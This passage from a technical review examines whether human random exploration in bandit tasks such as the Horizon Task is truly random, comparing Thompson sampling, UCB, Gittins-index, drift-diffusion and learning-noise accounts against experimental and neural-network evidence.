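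The third coefficient, w₃, is harder to interpret. If Tomov and colleagues gave safe machines the same tiny variance, a 1-point advantage of one safe machine over another contributes about 1.1 through the w₃ term, compared with 0.17 through w₁. The same advantage between two risky machines with T at 4 contributes only 0.001 through w₃. The w₃ term would then be almost the same for all risky pairs, and total uncertainty would mainly separate them from pairs whose values are known exactly. That would be a much weaker finding than noise that rises in step with uncertainty, which Thompson sampling requires.

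*Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* later used the same task but replaced ΔV/T with sign(ΔV)/T, so the term no longer depended on the size of the value difference. This change made the model easier to fit and improved its match to an independent dataset. People may be sensitive to total uncertainty in a different way than Thompson sampling predicts.

Tomov and colleagues clearly replicated the shift towards risky machines (F = 21.0, p = 0.000005). The RR curve was flatter than the SS curve, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (F = 3.4, p = 0.07), perhaps because the sample was small. In simulations of the same games, the hybrid earned more than UCB or Thompson sampling alone, and each of those earned more than softmax, so people could benefit from using both.

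The RR curve could also be flatter simply because people have worse estimates in RR games, since learning from variable payoffs is harder than remembering a fixed number. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras raise this possibility and rely on the model comparison to address it. But the model assumes that everyone learns like an ideal Kalman filter. If people make larger learning errors when payoffs vary, the fitted model will treat some of those errors, which grow with T, as randomness in choosing.

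The genetic results suggest that constant noise and uncertainty-dependent noise vary separately across people. Carriers of one variant of COMT, a gene that affects dopamine at the front of the brain, chose more randomly in every condition but had no detectable difference in sensitivity to total uncertainty. People with two copies of a variant of another dopamine-related gene, DARPP-32, were more sensitive to total uncertainty. The sample included only 116 people, so these associations need replication.

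The imaging results also point to two systems. Tomov and colleagues looked at two areas that an earlier study had linked to uncertainty. Activity in right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, close to the site that Zajkowski and colleagues stimulated, increased with relative uncertainty (p = 0.003) but not with total uncertainty. Activity in right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, farther back, increased with total uncertainty (p = 0.002) but not detectably with relative uncertainty, though the difference between these two effects was not significant (p = 0.09). The signal in the first area predicted variation in people's bias towards uncertain machines, and the signal in the second predicted variation in their randomness.

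Other models can fit better than the hybrid. Binz and Schulz trained neural networks to play bandit games while limiting how much information the networks' parameters could contain. Networks with very little capacity chose much as softmax does. Those with more capacity behaved more like Thompson samplers, and those with the most also showed a small uncertainty bonus. Fitted to the choices of Gershman's 44 participants, this family of networks had a BIC of 5,563, versus 6,159 for the hybrid, and was the best match for 32 people. The hybrid's terms still describe what the networks do, but people may not compute those terms directly.

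### Why uncertainty alone cannot explain the horizon effect

Tomov and colleagues define random exploration as variability in choices that rises with total uncertainty. The Horizon Task instead measures variability that rises with the number of choices remaining, and one can occur without the other.

Because short and long games begin with the same instructed plays, a Kalman filter gives the same ΔV and T in both at the first free choice. Plain Thompson sampling and UCB with a constant c therefore each predict the same choice probabilities whether one choice remains or six. They can't explain why exploration grows with the horizon, because neither rule takes future choices into account.

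If payoffs have a standard deviation of 8 and people have no strong prior expectations, the predicted noise, T, is 8 points in the [2 2] condition and 9.2 in the [1 3] condition. Normal errors of these sizes correspond to softmax noise scales of roughly 4.4 and 5.1. Both are within 0.2 points of the noise scales that Warren and colleagues estimated for people on placebo with one choice left, but well below their estimates with six choices left. The match with one choice left may be a coincidence, since ordinary errors could produce the same amount of noise, and someone making their last choice gains nothing from Thompson sampling.

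A modeller can fix the rule by multiplying both standard deviations by a factor g, which makes the choice probability Φ(ΔV/(gT)). *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* includes such a factor. If g doubles between horizon 1 and horizon 6, so does the noise. But this doesn't explain why g changes, and uncertainty can't be the reason because it is the same in both games.

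The value of information depends on the future, and the Gittins index shows how. For example, a diner might be able to visit an uncertain restaurant as often as they like and then switch permanently to a known one. The uncertain restaurant's index is the value the known one must have for switching immediately to be as good as trying the uncertain one first. When people learn about an option only by choosing it and its average payoff never changes, always choosing the option with the highest index gives the highest expected total payoff. This result assumes an endless future in which each payoff counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1.

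In the earlier example, the diner stays at the new restaurant if the first visit shows that it is worth 70, and otherwise leaves for the known one, now worth λ. The two plans are equally good when

λ / (1 − γ) = 55 + γ(½ · 70 + ½ · λ) / (1 − γ)

Solving for λ gives the index:

λ = (55 − 20γ) / (1 − γ/2)

The index rises with γ even though the diner's uncertainty stays the same. When γ is 0, future dinners don't count, and the index equals the expected value of 55. When γ is 0.5, the index is 60, the value of the known restaurant in the original example. The weights on all the dinners then add up to two, the number of dinners at which the two plans tied before. When γ is 0.9, the index is 67.3, so the chance to learn is worth 12.3 points at the first visit.

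### When more uncertainty should mean less exploration

Even with a fixed future, uncertainty is an imperfect guide to the value of information. A chooser may be uncertain about an option because it keeps changing or because its payoffs are noisy. UCB and Thompson sampling respond only to the resulting standard deviation. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) shows that the best response depends on the cause.

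In Piray's model, each machine's true average drifts by a random amount at every step, and the variance of this drift is the volatility, v. The variance of the payoffs around the current average is the outcome noise, which corresponds to s² in the Kalman filter. Before learning from each new payoff, the learner adds v to the variance of its estimate, since the average may have moved. Greater volatility and greater outcome noise both leave the learner more uncertain.

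The following figures come from applying the filter until the uncertainty settles, for a machine that someone plays at every step:

| Machine | Volatility | Outcome noise | Standard deviation of the estimate after a play | Typical change in the estimate from one play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 16 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| More volatile | 4 | 16 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Noisier payoffs | 1 | 45 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

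The learner is equally uncertain about the last two machines, but one more play changes the estimate twice as much for the volatile one. Such changes are useful because the learner can choose the machine if its estimate rises and another option if it falls. Suppose a machine's estimate is 60 and another option pays exactly 60. If the next play moves the estimate up or down by 1 point with equal chance, choosing the better option afterwards earns 60.5 on average. If the play moves it by 2 points, the average is 61.

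Piray proves that, for a given current uncertainty, the exploration bonus (the Gittins index minus the estimated mean) never falls as volatility rises and never rises as outcome noise rises. The proof for volatility generalises the example above. Faster drift spreads out the possible future estimates, and a chooser who can leave after bad news benefits from a wider spread.

For outcome noise, Piray compares a clean machine with a noisier copy that has the same average. Someone watching the clean machine could add random numbers to its payoffs and then follow any strategy that someone watching the noisy one could. Someone watching the noisy machine can't do the reverse, because they can't remove noise they haven't seen. The noisy machine's information can therefore never be worth more than the clean machine's.

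The condition "for a given current uncertainty" matters because, over many plays, noisy payoffs leave the learner more uncertain, which raises the bonus again. In Piray's simulations, this indirect effect was strong enough that the overall rate of exploration didn't simply reverse when an agent misjudged the noise. The index is also guaranteed to give the best choices only if options don't change while unchosen, but Piray's machines drift all the time.

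Confusing outcome noise with volatility can still make players lose more points. Piray simulated players choosing among four machines for 200 steps and measured how many points they lost compared with always choosing the best machine, giving later losses less weight. When the machines differed mainly in outcome noise, Thompson sampling lost 105 points and UCB lost 100. A player who never explored lost 85, and a rule Piray designed to separate noise from volatility lost 74. When the machines differed mainly in volatility, never exploring was by far the worst strategy, losing 323 points compared with 142 for Thompson sampling.

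Piray knows of no experiment that has tested these predictions on people. In an earlier study that bears on volatility, *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023) replaced the safe and risky labels with "stable" and "fluctuating". Both kinds of machine had noisy payoffs, but only the fluctuating machine's average drifted. In two experiments, with 501 and 484 people, the choice curve shifted towards the fluctuating machine (p = 0.013 and p = 0.001). This agrees with the volatility half of the theorem, but also with plain UCB, since people were more uncertain about the fluctuating machine.

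This study doesn't establish that volatility makes people choose more randomly, because two of its results conflict. Fan and colleagues report that the choice curve was steeper when both machines fluctuated than when both were stable, and they interpret this as more random choice. But a steeper curve means that people responded more strongly to differences in value, so their choices were less random. In contrast, the hybrid model fitted to individual choices in the first experiment gave a clearly positive weight of 1.06 on ΔV/T, which implies that choices became more random as total uncertainty rose.

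The safe-versus-risky experiments can't settle the outcome-noise half either, although people in them favoured the machine with noisier payoffs. After one play of each machine, people can learn nothing more about the safe one but can still learn about the risky one, so favouring the risky machine is consistent with the theorem. People are equally uncertain about both machines only at the first choice of a game. At that point, the safe machine's bonus under the theorem is at least as large as the risky machine's, because a single play reveals the safe machine's value completely.

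*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people avoid uncertainty instead of seeking it when their overall uncertainty is very high. A direct test of Piray's prediction would therefore have to match people's uncertainty about two machines, vary only the noise in the machines' payoffs, and check whether people prefer the one they would learn more from.

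## Is random exploration really random?

Horizon studies and uncertainty studies both measure randomness indirectly, because the fitted noise includes any variation in choices that the model fails to predict. That variation may come from chance events in the brain or from a rule that the researchers left out of the model, as with the person who avoided a former partner.

Suppose a participant in the Horizon Task always chooses the machine that paid more on its latest play. In a [2 2] game, the left machine has paid 50 and then 60, and the right machine 62 and then 52. The participant chooses the left machine because 60 is more than 52, although the right machine has the higher average (57 against 55). A model that compares averages can explain this choice only as noise.

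The amount of noise follows from the payoffs. Let D₁ be the left machine's advantage on the first play of each machine, and D₂ its advantage on the second. The participant uses only D₂, which equals

D₂ = (D₁ + D₂)/2 + (D₂ − D₁)/2

The first term is the difference between the averages. The second has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 points when the payoffs' standard deviation is 8 points. If the payoffs are bell-shaped with equal spread, the two terms are also independent, so the participant's choices look exactly like those of someone who compares averages and adds a random error. The equivalent softmax noise scale is about 4.4 points, close to the 4.2 that Warren and colleagues estimated in [2 2] games for people on placebo with one choice left. If the participant compared averages in short games and latest payoffs in long ones, the fitted noise would grow with the horizon even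 though every choice followed a fixed rule.

### Showing people the same game twice

A participant with such a rule makes the same choice whenever the same payoffs appear. Wang and Wilson tested for this by repeating games without telling the participants. The second version of a game came several minutes after the first, with the same instructed plays and payoffs. Eighty students took part, and the main analysis kept the 65 who reliably found the better machine by the end of long games. They played 154 games on average, including about 65 repeated pairs. Adding the other 15 students didn't change the main results.

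Let p be the probability that a person takes the machine with the lower average. If every choice depends on a new and independent random draw, the person takes the lower machine both times with probability p² and the higher machine both times with probability (1 − p)². The probability that the two choices differ is what remains:

P(inconsistent) = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

If p is 0.3, the person takes the lower machine twice in 9% of pairs and the higher machine twice in 49%, so the choices differ in the other 42%. Someone who follows a fixed rule might also take the lower machine in 30% of games, but their two choices in each pair would always match.

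People can also fall between these extremes. Suppose some feature of the payoffs gives a person a 10% chance of taking the lower machine in half of the games and a 50% chance in the other half. The average is still 30%, but the person's choices differ in 18% of the first group of pairs and 50% of the second, or 34% overall. In general, if p is the average chance of taking the lower machine, inconsistency is below 2p(1 − p) by twice the variance of that chance across games. Any influence that the two versions of a game share therefore makes people more consistent.

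The difference in reward between the machines is one such influence that is already known, because people rarely choose the lower-reward machine when the difference is large. Wang and Wilson therefore calculated 2p(1 − p) separately for each combination of reward difference and information condition, then averaged the results, weighted by how often each combination occurred. They checked the method on simulated players whose noise was entirely random, and these players were as inconsistent as the formula predicts.

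In both information conditions and at both horizons, the students' inconsistency was clearly above the prediction of zero (t(64) from 9.55 to 17.93) and reliably below the prediction for independent noise (t(64) from 3.12 to 4.83). Some of what counts as noise in the standard model must therefore be a consistent response to the payoffs on the screen.

Inconsistency also rose with the horizon, in both [1 3] games (t(64) = 5.41) and [2 2] games (t(64) = 6.26). This rules out a purely deterministic account based on the payoffs, such as the switch from averages to latest payoffs. That switch would make people choose the lower machine more often in long games, but they would choose it both times. If only a hidden rule of this kind grew stronger, people would become more consistent.

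Wang and Wilson estimated the size of each part by splitting the standard model's noise term into deterministic noise, which has the same value in both versions of a game, and random noise, which takes a new value each time. They fitted both for each person at each horizon, along with the information bonus and side preference. Deterministic noise accounted for about 14% of the total noise variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. Shares of variance make the difference look larger than it is in points, because random noise with six times the variance of deterministic noise has only about 2.4 times its standard deviation.

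Between horizon 1 and horizon 6, the standard deviation of the random part rose by 7.1 points and that of the deterministic part by 2.6 points. These increases were proportionally similar, so the variance added by the longer horizon is also about 14% deterministic and 86% random. Wang and Wilson point out that people would produce the same pattern if they simply gave less weight to reward in long games.

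### Why 14% is a lower bound

The repeated-games test detects only deterministic influences that come from the current game. Anything that changed between the two versions counts as random noise, even if it completely determined the choice. Wang and Wilson's examples include where people looked, for how long, and whether they were fidgeting. Habits that span games also count as noise. For example, a participant who always switches sides after a bad result might choose left the first time and right the second, depending on the previous game. The 14% is therefore a minimum for the deterministic share, and the remaining 86% is a maximum for the random share.

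The fitting method also underestimates deterministic noise. To test parameter recovery, Wang and Wilson simulated choices with known amounts of each kind of noise and fitted their model to the simulated data. The fitted standard deviation was 1.01 times the true value for random noise, but only 0.68 times the true value for deterministic noise. They suggest this is because each repeated pair gives two samples of the random noise but only one of the deterministic noise.

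If the same bias affected the real data, the fitted deterministic variance would be 46% (0.68²) of its true value. Correcting for this raises the estimated deterministic share from 14% to about 26%, and the upper end of the interval from 29% to about 47%. The correction is rough because the bias may differ between people and noise levels. Still, the deterministic share could be well above 14% even before considering gaze or fidgeting.

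Wang and Wilson also checked their method by removing the effect of the information condition from the model, which turned a known influence on choice into a hidden one. The estimate of deterministic noise rose and the estimate of random noise stayed the same, as expected if the method works.

Some influences could push the estimate in the other direction. A participant who recognised a game and remembered the earlier choice might repeat it, and the agreement would count in the model as a response to the payoffs. Slow changes in a person's state could have the same effect. The model assumes that random noise in one game is unrelated to random noise in another, but Sanborn and colleagues describe evidence that errors persist over long stretches of a task. When people try to press a key a thousand times at 3-second intervals, their errors remain correlated across many presses. If a preference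 for the left side drifted in the same way and lasted several minutes, it would affect both versions of a game and look like deterministic noise. Most of the evidence for such persistence comes from tasks in which people make estimates rather than choose between two options, so its importance here is uncertain.

The repeated gambles showed that people choose inconsistently even when they have no reason to explore. Sanborn and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people saw exactly the same sequences of visual cues more than once and combined the cues in each sequence to decide which category was correct. After allowing for sensory and response errors, about two thirds of the departures from the best answer were random and the rest were systematic. Randomness of this size is therefore not unique to exploration.

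### Can a more flexible model predict the extra variability?

Another way to look for hidden rules is to train a neural network, a model with many adjustable values that can learn complicated relationships between inputs and outputs from examples. If the extra variability in long games follows a pattern that the softmax rule can't express, a network should be able to predict it, and its improvement in accuracy over the softmax rule should be larger in long games than in short ones.

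Luo and colleagues tried this with data from 1,392 people, aged 10 to 74, who had played 169,376 games in earlier studies. They used several kinds of network, including some that process the plays in order and some that can relate any play to any other. The inputs were the four instructed plays and their payoffs, the horizon and the information condition. In some analyses the networks also received the person's identity, so they could learn individual habits. The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the games, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested them on the rest.

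The measure is how often a model correctly predicts the first free choice. The logistic baseline is the standard softmax model of that choice. The network figures are averages over the different kinds of network, and the gaps are those that Luo and colleagues report, some of which differ slightly from the rounded accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy, 1 choice left | Accuracy, 6 choices left | Gap (percentage points) |
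|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, one fit for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Networks without identity | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Logistic, separate fit for each person | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| Networks with identity | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Logistic, first games only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 11.3 |
| Networks, first games only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
| Networks with earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

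In long games, the networks were no more accurate than the logistic model unless they were given participants' identities. With that information, they beat the individual logistic fits by about 2 percentage points at both horizons. People evidently have habits that the standard model misses, but even after the networks captured some of them, long games remained harder to predict than short ones by almost the same margin.

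Accuracy understates how much the networks learned because it ignores how confident each prediction was. The best network gave an average probability of about 65% to the choices people made, compared with about 58% for the logistic model (geometric means calculated from the reported fits). Much of the gain came from better distinguishing nearly certain choices from close ones.

People may change their strategy as they gain experience, so Luo and colleagues also analysed each person's first game separately. The accuracy gap between short and long games was smaller for the networks than for the logistic model, and the researchers suggest that the networks had found some structure in long games. The accuracies don't support this. The gap was smaller only because the networks were less accurate than the logistic model by 5.3 points in short games and 1.4 in long ones.

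The first-game test is also small, with about 139 games (a tenth of 1,392), or roughly 70 at each horizon. The standard error is therefore about 5 percentage points for each accuracy and about 7 for the gap between them. All the kinds of network were tested on the same games, so their agreement adds little evidence. The gap also persists in the much larger analyses, which is stronger evidence that a learned strategy is not the only cause, though those analyses include experienced players.

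Finally, Luo and colleagues let networks carry information from one game to the next, with an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. The fitted weights were low, from 0.02 to 0.25, and long games remained harder to predict. But the networks received only the instructed plays and conditions of earlier games, not the free choices or their rewards, so they couldn't take into account that a person had explored in the last game and been disappointed. They were also slightly less accurate than individual logistic fits at both horizons. The test therefore gives little reason to dismiss the influence of earlier games.

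Within long games, the network's accuracy generally rose over the six free choices. A shrinking horizon could explain this rise, but people learning which machine is better could explain it just as well. The last free choice was still less predictable than the only free choice in a short game, although no choices followed either one. This may be partly because the network had to predict later choices from its own earlier predictions instead of the person's actual choices.

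In some bandit tasks, a flexible network can find a great deal of structure that a conventional learning model would treat as noise. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 862 people among four options whose payoffs drifted over 150 plays. The best conventional model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it, and a network with a flexible memory predicted 68.3%, compared with 25% by chance. A version that kept the conventional model's structure but allowed any form of learning rule reached only 60.8%. The structure that the conventional model missed was in how people remembered the past.

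The Horizon Task leaves less room for such structure, because only four plays come before the first free choice and the payoffs usually stay on the screen. Still, the network's advantage in Eckstein and colleagues' study grew with more training data. Luo and colleagues had many people but only about 122 games from each, with about 97 available for training. An unusual personal rule would be hard to learn from 97 choices, especially if the person used it only in long games.

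### Low accuracy without more noise

Choices can become less predictable even when noise stays the same, if the options move closer together in total value. In [1 3] games, an information bonus can cause this. Suppose the noise scale is 4 points and the more informative machine is 8 points behind. A person with no information bonus chooses the other machine 88% of the time, so even a perfect model of that person predicts only 88% of choices correctly. With a bonus of 8 points, the person chooses each machine equally often, and a perfect model's accuracy falls to 50%.

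The same bonus makes other games easier to predict. When the averages are equal, the best possible accuracy rises from 50% to 88%, and when the informative machine is 8 points ahead, it rises from 88% to 98%. Averaged over the three cases, it rises from 75% to 79%. Since the informative machine is ahead about as often as it is behind, a bonus that grows from zero should make long games slightly more predictable overall.

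The effect reverses if people start out disliking the unfamiliar machine. Someone with a bonus of −8 points at horizon 1 and zero at horizon 6 would go from 79% to 75% in the same three cases, with no change in noise. So in [1 3] games, more directed exploration can widen or narrow the accuracy gap, depending on how people treat the unfamiliar machine when only one choice remains.

The [2 2] games avoid this problem because the information bonus has no effect there. Luo and colleagues fitted the logistic model separately to these games and found more decision noise at horizon 6 (t = 14.97, 1,390 people). Noise also clearly increased in the [1 3] games (t = 12.25, 1,268 people). These results, along with the greater inconsistency that Wang and Wilson found in [2 2] games, show that the information bonus can't be the whole explanation.

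But these [2 2] results come from the logistic model, whose noise includes any structure the model fails to capture. The network accuracies combine [1 3] and [2 2] games, so they don't show how well a flexible model predicts the extra variability in [2 2] games, where information is equal. Testing the networks on [2 2] games alone would distinguish the two explanations using the same data.

### Influences that nobody recorded

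Luo and colleagues titled their paper *Random Exploration is Random*, but they make a weaker claim in the discussion. They write that the remaining gap "does not by itself establish irreducible stochasticity" and describe the results as consistent with a random component. The results support this weaker claim better than the title. They show that the extra variability isn't just a product of the logistic model's simplicity, but they can't rule out patterns that depend on something missing from the network's data.

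Unpredictable behaviour can serve the purpose of random exploration whether or not anything random happens in the brain. For example, a participant could choose the left machine whenever the seconds on a clock are even. This rule is deterministic, but a network that receives only payoffs and task conditions could not predict the choices, and they would differ about half the time in repeated games. The participant would still explore as well as someone tossing a coin, because the clock is unrelated to the payoffs.

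Gaze is a more realistic hidden influence. *The formation of preference in risky choice* first removed the part of each choice between gambles that expected utility could predict. The probability of choosing a gamble was still 0.29 higher on average when people had looked at it more than the other one. A model without eye-tracking data would have treated that difference as noise. People may look longer at an option because they are already about to choose it, so gaze can improve prediction without causing the choice.

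Arousal, the body's general level of alertness, also affects choices. Pupil size is a common measure of arousal when the lighting is constant. *Dynamic modulation of decision biases by brainstem arousal systems* reports that pupil responses accounted for trial-to-trial changes in people's decision bias that would have looked random without the pupil measurements.

The most direct evidence on exploration comes from monkeys. In *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics*, Shourkeshti, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2025) recorded two macaques over 21,793 choices among three options whose chances of reward kept changing. The monkeys' pupils grew over several choices before a period of exploration and began to shrink as soon as it started. Pupil size predicted the start of exploration even after accounting for the history of rewards, so part of the apparent randomness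 reflected a measurable state. But pupils were on average only 0.23 standard deviations larger during exploration, which is too little to predict most individual choices.

Evidence from people doing the Horizon Task is weaker. Barkay, Gabay and Hertz (2026), in *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors selectively*, measured the pupils of 35 people during 320 games each. Pupils were slightly larger when people took the lower-value machine, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Arousal may still matter, since pupil size is an indirect measure and the sample was small. But these data give little reason to expect that adding arousal to a model would remove the effect of the horizon.

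To explain that effect, a hidden influence must also disturb choices more when six remain than when one does. Boredom that builds up over a session wouldn't do this by itself, because Wang and Wilson mixed short and long games in random order. It would have to make people less careful specifically in long games, perhaps because they can see that they will have another chance. Luo and colleagues propose recording gaze, movement, pupil size and heart rate alongside choices. If those measurements improved predictions equally at both horizons, the difference in noise between the horizons would remain, as it did when the networks accounted for who was playing. A larger improvement in long games would show that some of what now counts as random exploration depends on a state that researchers can measure.

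## Which mental process produces the extra variability?

To choose between the two machines in the Horizon Task, participants have to estimate each one's average payoff and compare the estimates. Choices could be more variable in long games because people give reward less weight in the comparison, end the comparison sooner, estimate the averages less accurately, ignore them on some choices, or stop paying attention for a while. Each of these would make choices less consistent with the averages on the screen, so telling them apart requires response times, longer records of choices, or options that are plainly bad.

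### A weaker signal or a lower threshold

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice as a build-up of evidence over time. The running total of evidence starts at zero. A signal moves it steadily towards one option, and random fluctuations are added along the way. The person chooses the right machine if the total first reaches a threshold, a, and the left machine if it first reaches −a.

Feng and colleagues applied a version of this model to the Horizon Task in which the signal depends on reward. Let ΔR be the right machine's lead in observed average, w the weight of reward in the signal, and f the standard deviation of the fluctuation over one second. Without a side preference or an information bonus,

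P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2awΔR / f²))

This is the softmax rule with a noise scale of

τ = f² / (2aw)

Halving the weight on reward, halving the threshold and doubling f² all double τ, so choices alone can't show which of them happened. Response times help because the average time to reach a threshold follows a different formula:

decision time = (a / wΔR) × tanh(awΔR / f²)

Here tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The following figures come from the two formulas, with f fixed at 1 and the other values chosen so that τ starts at 4 points:

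| Change | Chooses a machine that is 8 points ahead | Decision time, 8 points apart | Decision time, equal averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.27 s | 0.36 s |
| Half the weight on reward | 73% | 0.33 s | 0.36 s |
| Half the threshold | 73% | 0.08 s | 0.09 s |

Halving the threshold makes every decision much faster, whereas halving the weight slows decisions between machines that differ and does not change decisions between equal machines.

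Feng and colleagues analyzed the response times of 46 people and found signs of both a weaker signal and a lower threshold in long games. People took about 0.7 seconds over the first free choice, compared with about 0.4 seconds for most instructed plays, so they probably made the decision at that point. In long games, their response times depended less on the reward difference, as expected if the signal was weaker. Their baseline response time was also shorter, as expected if the threshold was lower.

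In the fitted model, reward had about 0.65 times as much weight at horizon 6 as at horizon 1 (t(45) = 6.65), and the threshold was about 0.93 times as high (t(45) = 3.55). The noise τ depends on the product of the two, and the drop in reward's weight accounts for about 86% of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Together, the two changes imply that noise grew only 1.7 times, whereas the softmax estimate was 2.2 to 2.3 times. Some of the gap may come from the starting point of the running total, which also depended less on reward in long games.

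Feng and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio, because multiplying the signal, the fluctuation and the threshold by the same number changes neither choices nor response times. They therefore can't tell whether the signal shrank or the fluctuation grew. Still, greater fluctuation alone doesn't fit the results well. It would lower the fitted weight and the fitted threshold in the same proportion, but the threshold barely moved. It would also weaken the influence of information on the signal, but that influence became stronger in long games (t(45) = 6.55). For greater fluctuation to explain these results, people would also have to raise their thresholds and value information more as their evidence became noisier.

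Brain recordings could help distinguish a weaker signal from greater fluctuation. A weaker signal should reduce the brain's average response to reward, while greater fluctuation should make individual responses more variable without changing the average. Feng and colleagues cite earlier reports that brain activity in monkeys and people is more variable during exploration. Those reports support greater fluctuation, but they come from other tasks.

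Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, fitted a similar model to 141 younger adults (average age 21) and 157 older adults (average age 69). In long games, the younger adults again showed a large drop in the weight on reward and a small drop in the threshold. Older adults had similar decision noise to younger adults in short games, but it increased less in long ones. Their threshold was higher in both short and long games, and did not fall in the long ones. The weight they gave to reward fell only slightly, partly because it was already low in short games.

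Phelps and colleagues attribute older adults' reduced random exploration mainly to the higher threshold. To estimate its effect, they recalculated the older adults' noise scale using the younger adults' thresholds. This raised the noise scale by 18.5% at horizon 1 and 29.4% at horizon 6, so the ratio between the two horizons grew by only 9%. A higher threshold therefore makes older adults' choices less noisy at both horizons but does little to explain why their noise increases less from horizon 1 to horizon 6. The smaller drop in the weight on reward probably explains more of this difference.

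In Wang and Wilson's repeated games, random and deterministic noise increased in similar proportions as the horizon grew. A lower threshold or greater fluctuation would increase only the random part. Less weight on reward would increase both, because the model expresses both in points. Suppose a habit adds 2 units of evidence for the left machine and each point of reward adds half a unit. The habit is then worth 4 points. If each point adds only a quarter of a unit, the same habit is worth 8.

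This argument works only for habits that are separate from the reward signal. If a person overweights the latest payoff, for example, that distortion is part of the signal and shrinks with it. The estimate of deterministic noise is also imprecise, so the equal growth is suggestive at best. Still, both the equal growth and the response times suggest that reward has less influence on the decision.

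### Errors in learning the payoffs

The drift-diffusion analysis assumes that people know the averages exactly. If someone misjudges an average, the true reward difference will predict both their choices and their response times less well, and the estimated signal will be weaker. Learning noise could therefore produce much of the same pattern.

A model with learning noise adds a random error, e, to the update of an option's estimated value:

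new m = m + k(r − m) + e

In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, the standard deviation of the error e is a fixed fraction, ζ, of the size of the update, |k(r − m)|, where m is the estimate, r the payoff and k the learning rate. In the earlier Kalman filter example, a payoff of 10 raised the estimate from 0 to 8.6. If ζ is 0.5, the error has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the new estimate falls between 4.3 and 12.9 about two thirds of the time. If the payoff matches the estimate, the update is zero and there is no error.

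Choice noise makes people switch back and forth, whereas a learning error lasts, as with the misremembered meal. *Adaptive tuning* found that people with more choice noise switched much more often (a rank correlation of 0.71), while those with more learning noise switched slightly less often (−0.14). People with more of either kind of noise chose the better option less often.

Another way to separate learning noise from choice noise is to show people what both options paid, so that they gain no extra information by picking the option that seems worse. Across two experiments with 59 people, learning noise accounted for most of the choices that did not maximise estimated value. When people saw both payoffs, in the best model they always chose the option with the higher estimate, and learning errors explained every departure from the correct choice. When people saw only the payoff of the option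 they had chosen, the best model also included softmax noise. Choice noise therefore appeared when it could provide information, as expected of exploration, but it produced less of the variability than learning noise did.

The options' values in those experiments kept changing, so people had to keep updating their estimates. Sanborn and colleagues also describe a bandit task with smoothly changing values, in which the best model had noise proportional to the size of each update. The Horizon Task requires much less learning, since people see only four payoffs before the first free choice. Learning noise could therefore be the main source of variability when values keep changing but a minor source in the Horizon Task.

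*Adaptive tuning* then tested whether people adjust the two kinds of noise separately. Participants chose between two options under three conditions. In the first, each option's average payoff stayed fixed for a short round. In the second, the averages also stayed fixed, but the payoffs were noisier relative to the difference between the averages. In the third, the volatile condition, the averages drifted over a long round. The analysis covered 154 people, and the results were replicated in a second group of 142.

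In the volatile condition, people had more choice noise than in either of the others (z = 4.4 for both comparisons) and less learning noise (z = −2.8 and −4.4). The two adjustments were uncorrelated across people (rank correlation −0.03). Simulations suggest why they went in opposite directions. When averages drift, a given amount of learning noise reduces reward more, because each payoff is more informative about the current average, and a given amount of choice noise reduces it less. After people's adjustments, learning noise removed about 12% of the reward advantage that an agent without it would have had, and choice noise removed about 4%. Both losses were nearly the same in the volatile condition as in the one with noisier payoffs.

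Learning noise can explain the horizon effect only if people learn less precisely from the same four instructed plays when they can see that six choices will follow. This is possible, since people evidently can adjust their precision. But people in the volatile condition learned more precisely when precision was more useful, and accurate estimates are more useful in a long game because they inform more choices. By the same logic, learning noise should fall in long games.

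An experimenter could test this by showing each machine's running average on the screen. That would prevent most learning errors, and any remaining horizon effect would have to come from the comparison or the response.

### Choices that ignore what people know

Value-free randomness enters at the moment of choice. It can lead a chocolate lover to pick spinach ice cream. *Dissociating different forms of random exploration* (Dubois, Habicht and colleagues, 2019) reports a preliminary experiment in which 60 people picked apples from three trees, either once or six times. Larger apples were worth more. Before choosing, people saw three sample apples from one kind of tree, one from a second kind and none from a third. They also saw one apple from a fourth kind, whose average apple size was one unit below that of the worst of the others.

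The model combined epsilon-greedy and softmax choice:

P(tree i) = (1 − ε) × softmax(i) + ε / 3

The best of 12 models included the ε term, softmax noise, a bonus for uncertainty and a bonus for completely new trees. Softmax noise and ε both increased with a longer horizon, but neither increase was quite significant (p = 0.054 and p = 0.052).

*Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* used the same kind of task with 580 people, enough to measure small effects. The researchers published their hypotheses before collecting the data. They compared the only pick in short rounds with the first pick in long ones:

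| Measure | 1 pick | First of 6 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the best-looking tree | 52.1% | 42.1% |
| Picked a new tree | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| Picked the low-value tree | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Fitted ε | 0.099 | 0.134 |

The increases in low-value picks and in ε were both highly reliable (p < 0.001) but small. Even if people otherwise always took the best-looking tree, raising ε by 3.5 percentage points would move only about 2.3 points of choices away from it, because a third of the random picks would still land there. Choices of the best-looking tree fell by 10 points, and most of those lost choices went to new trees. Value-free randomness therefore accounts for only a small part of the exploration in this task.

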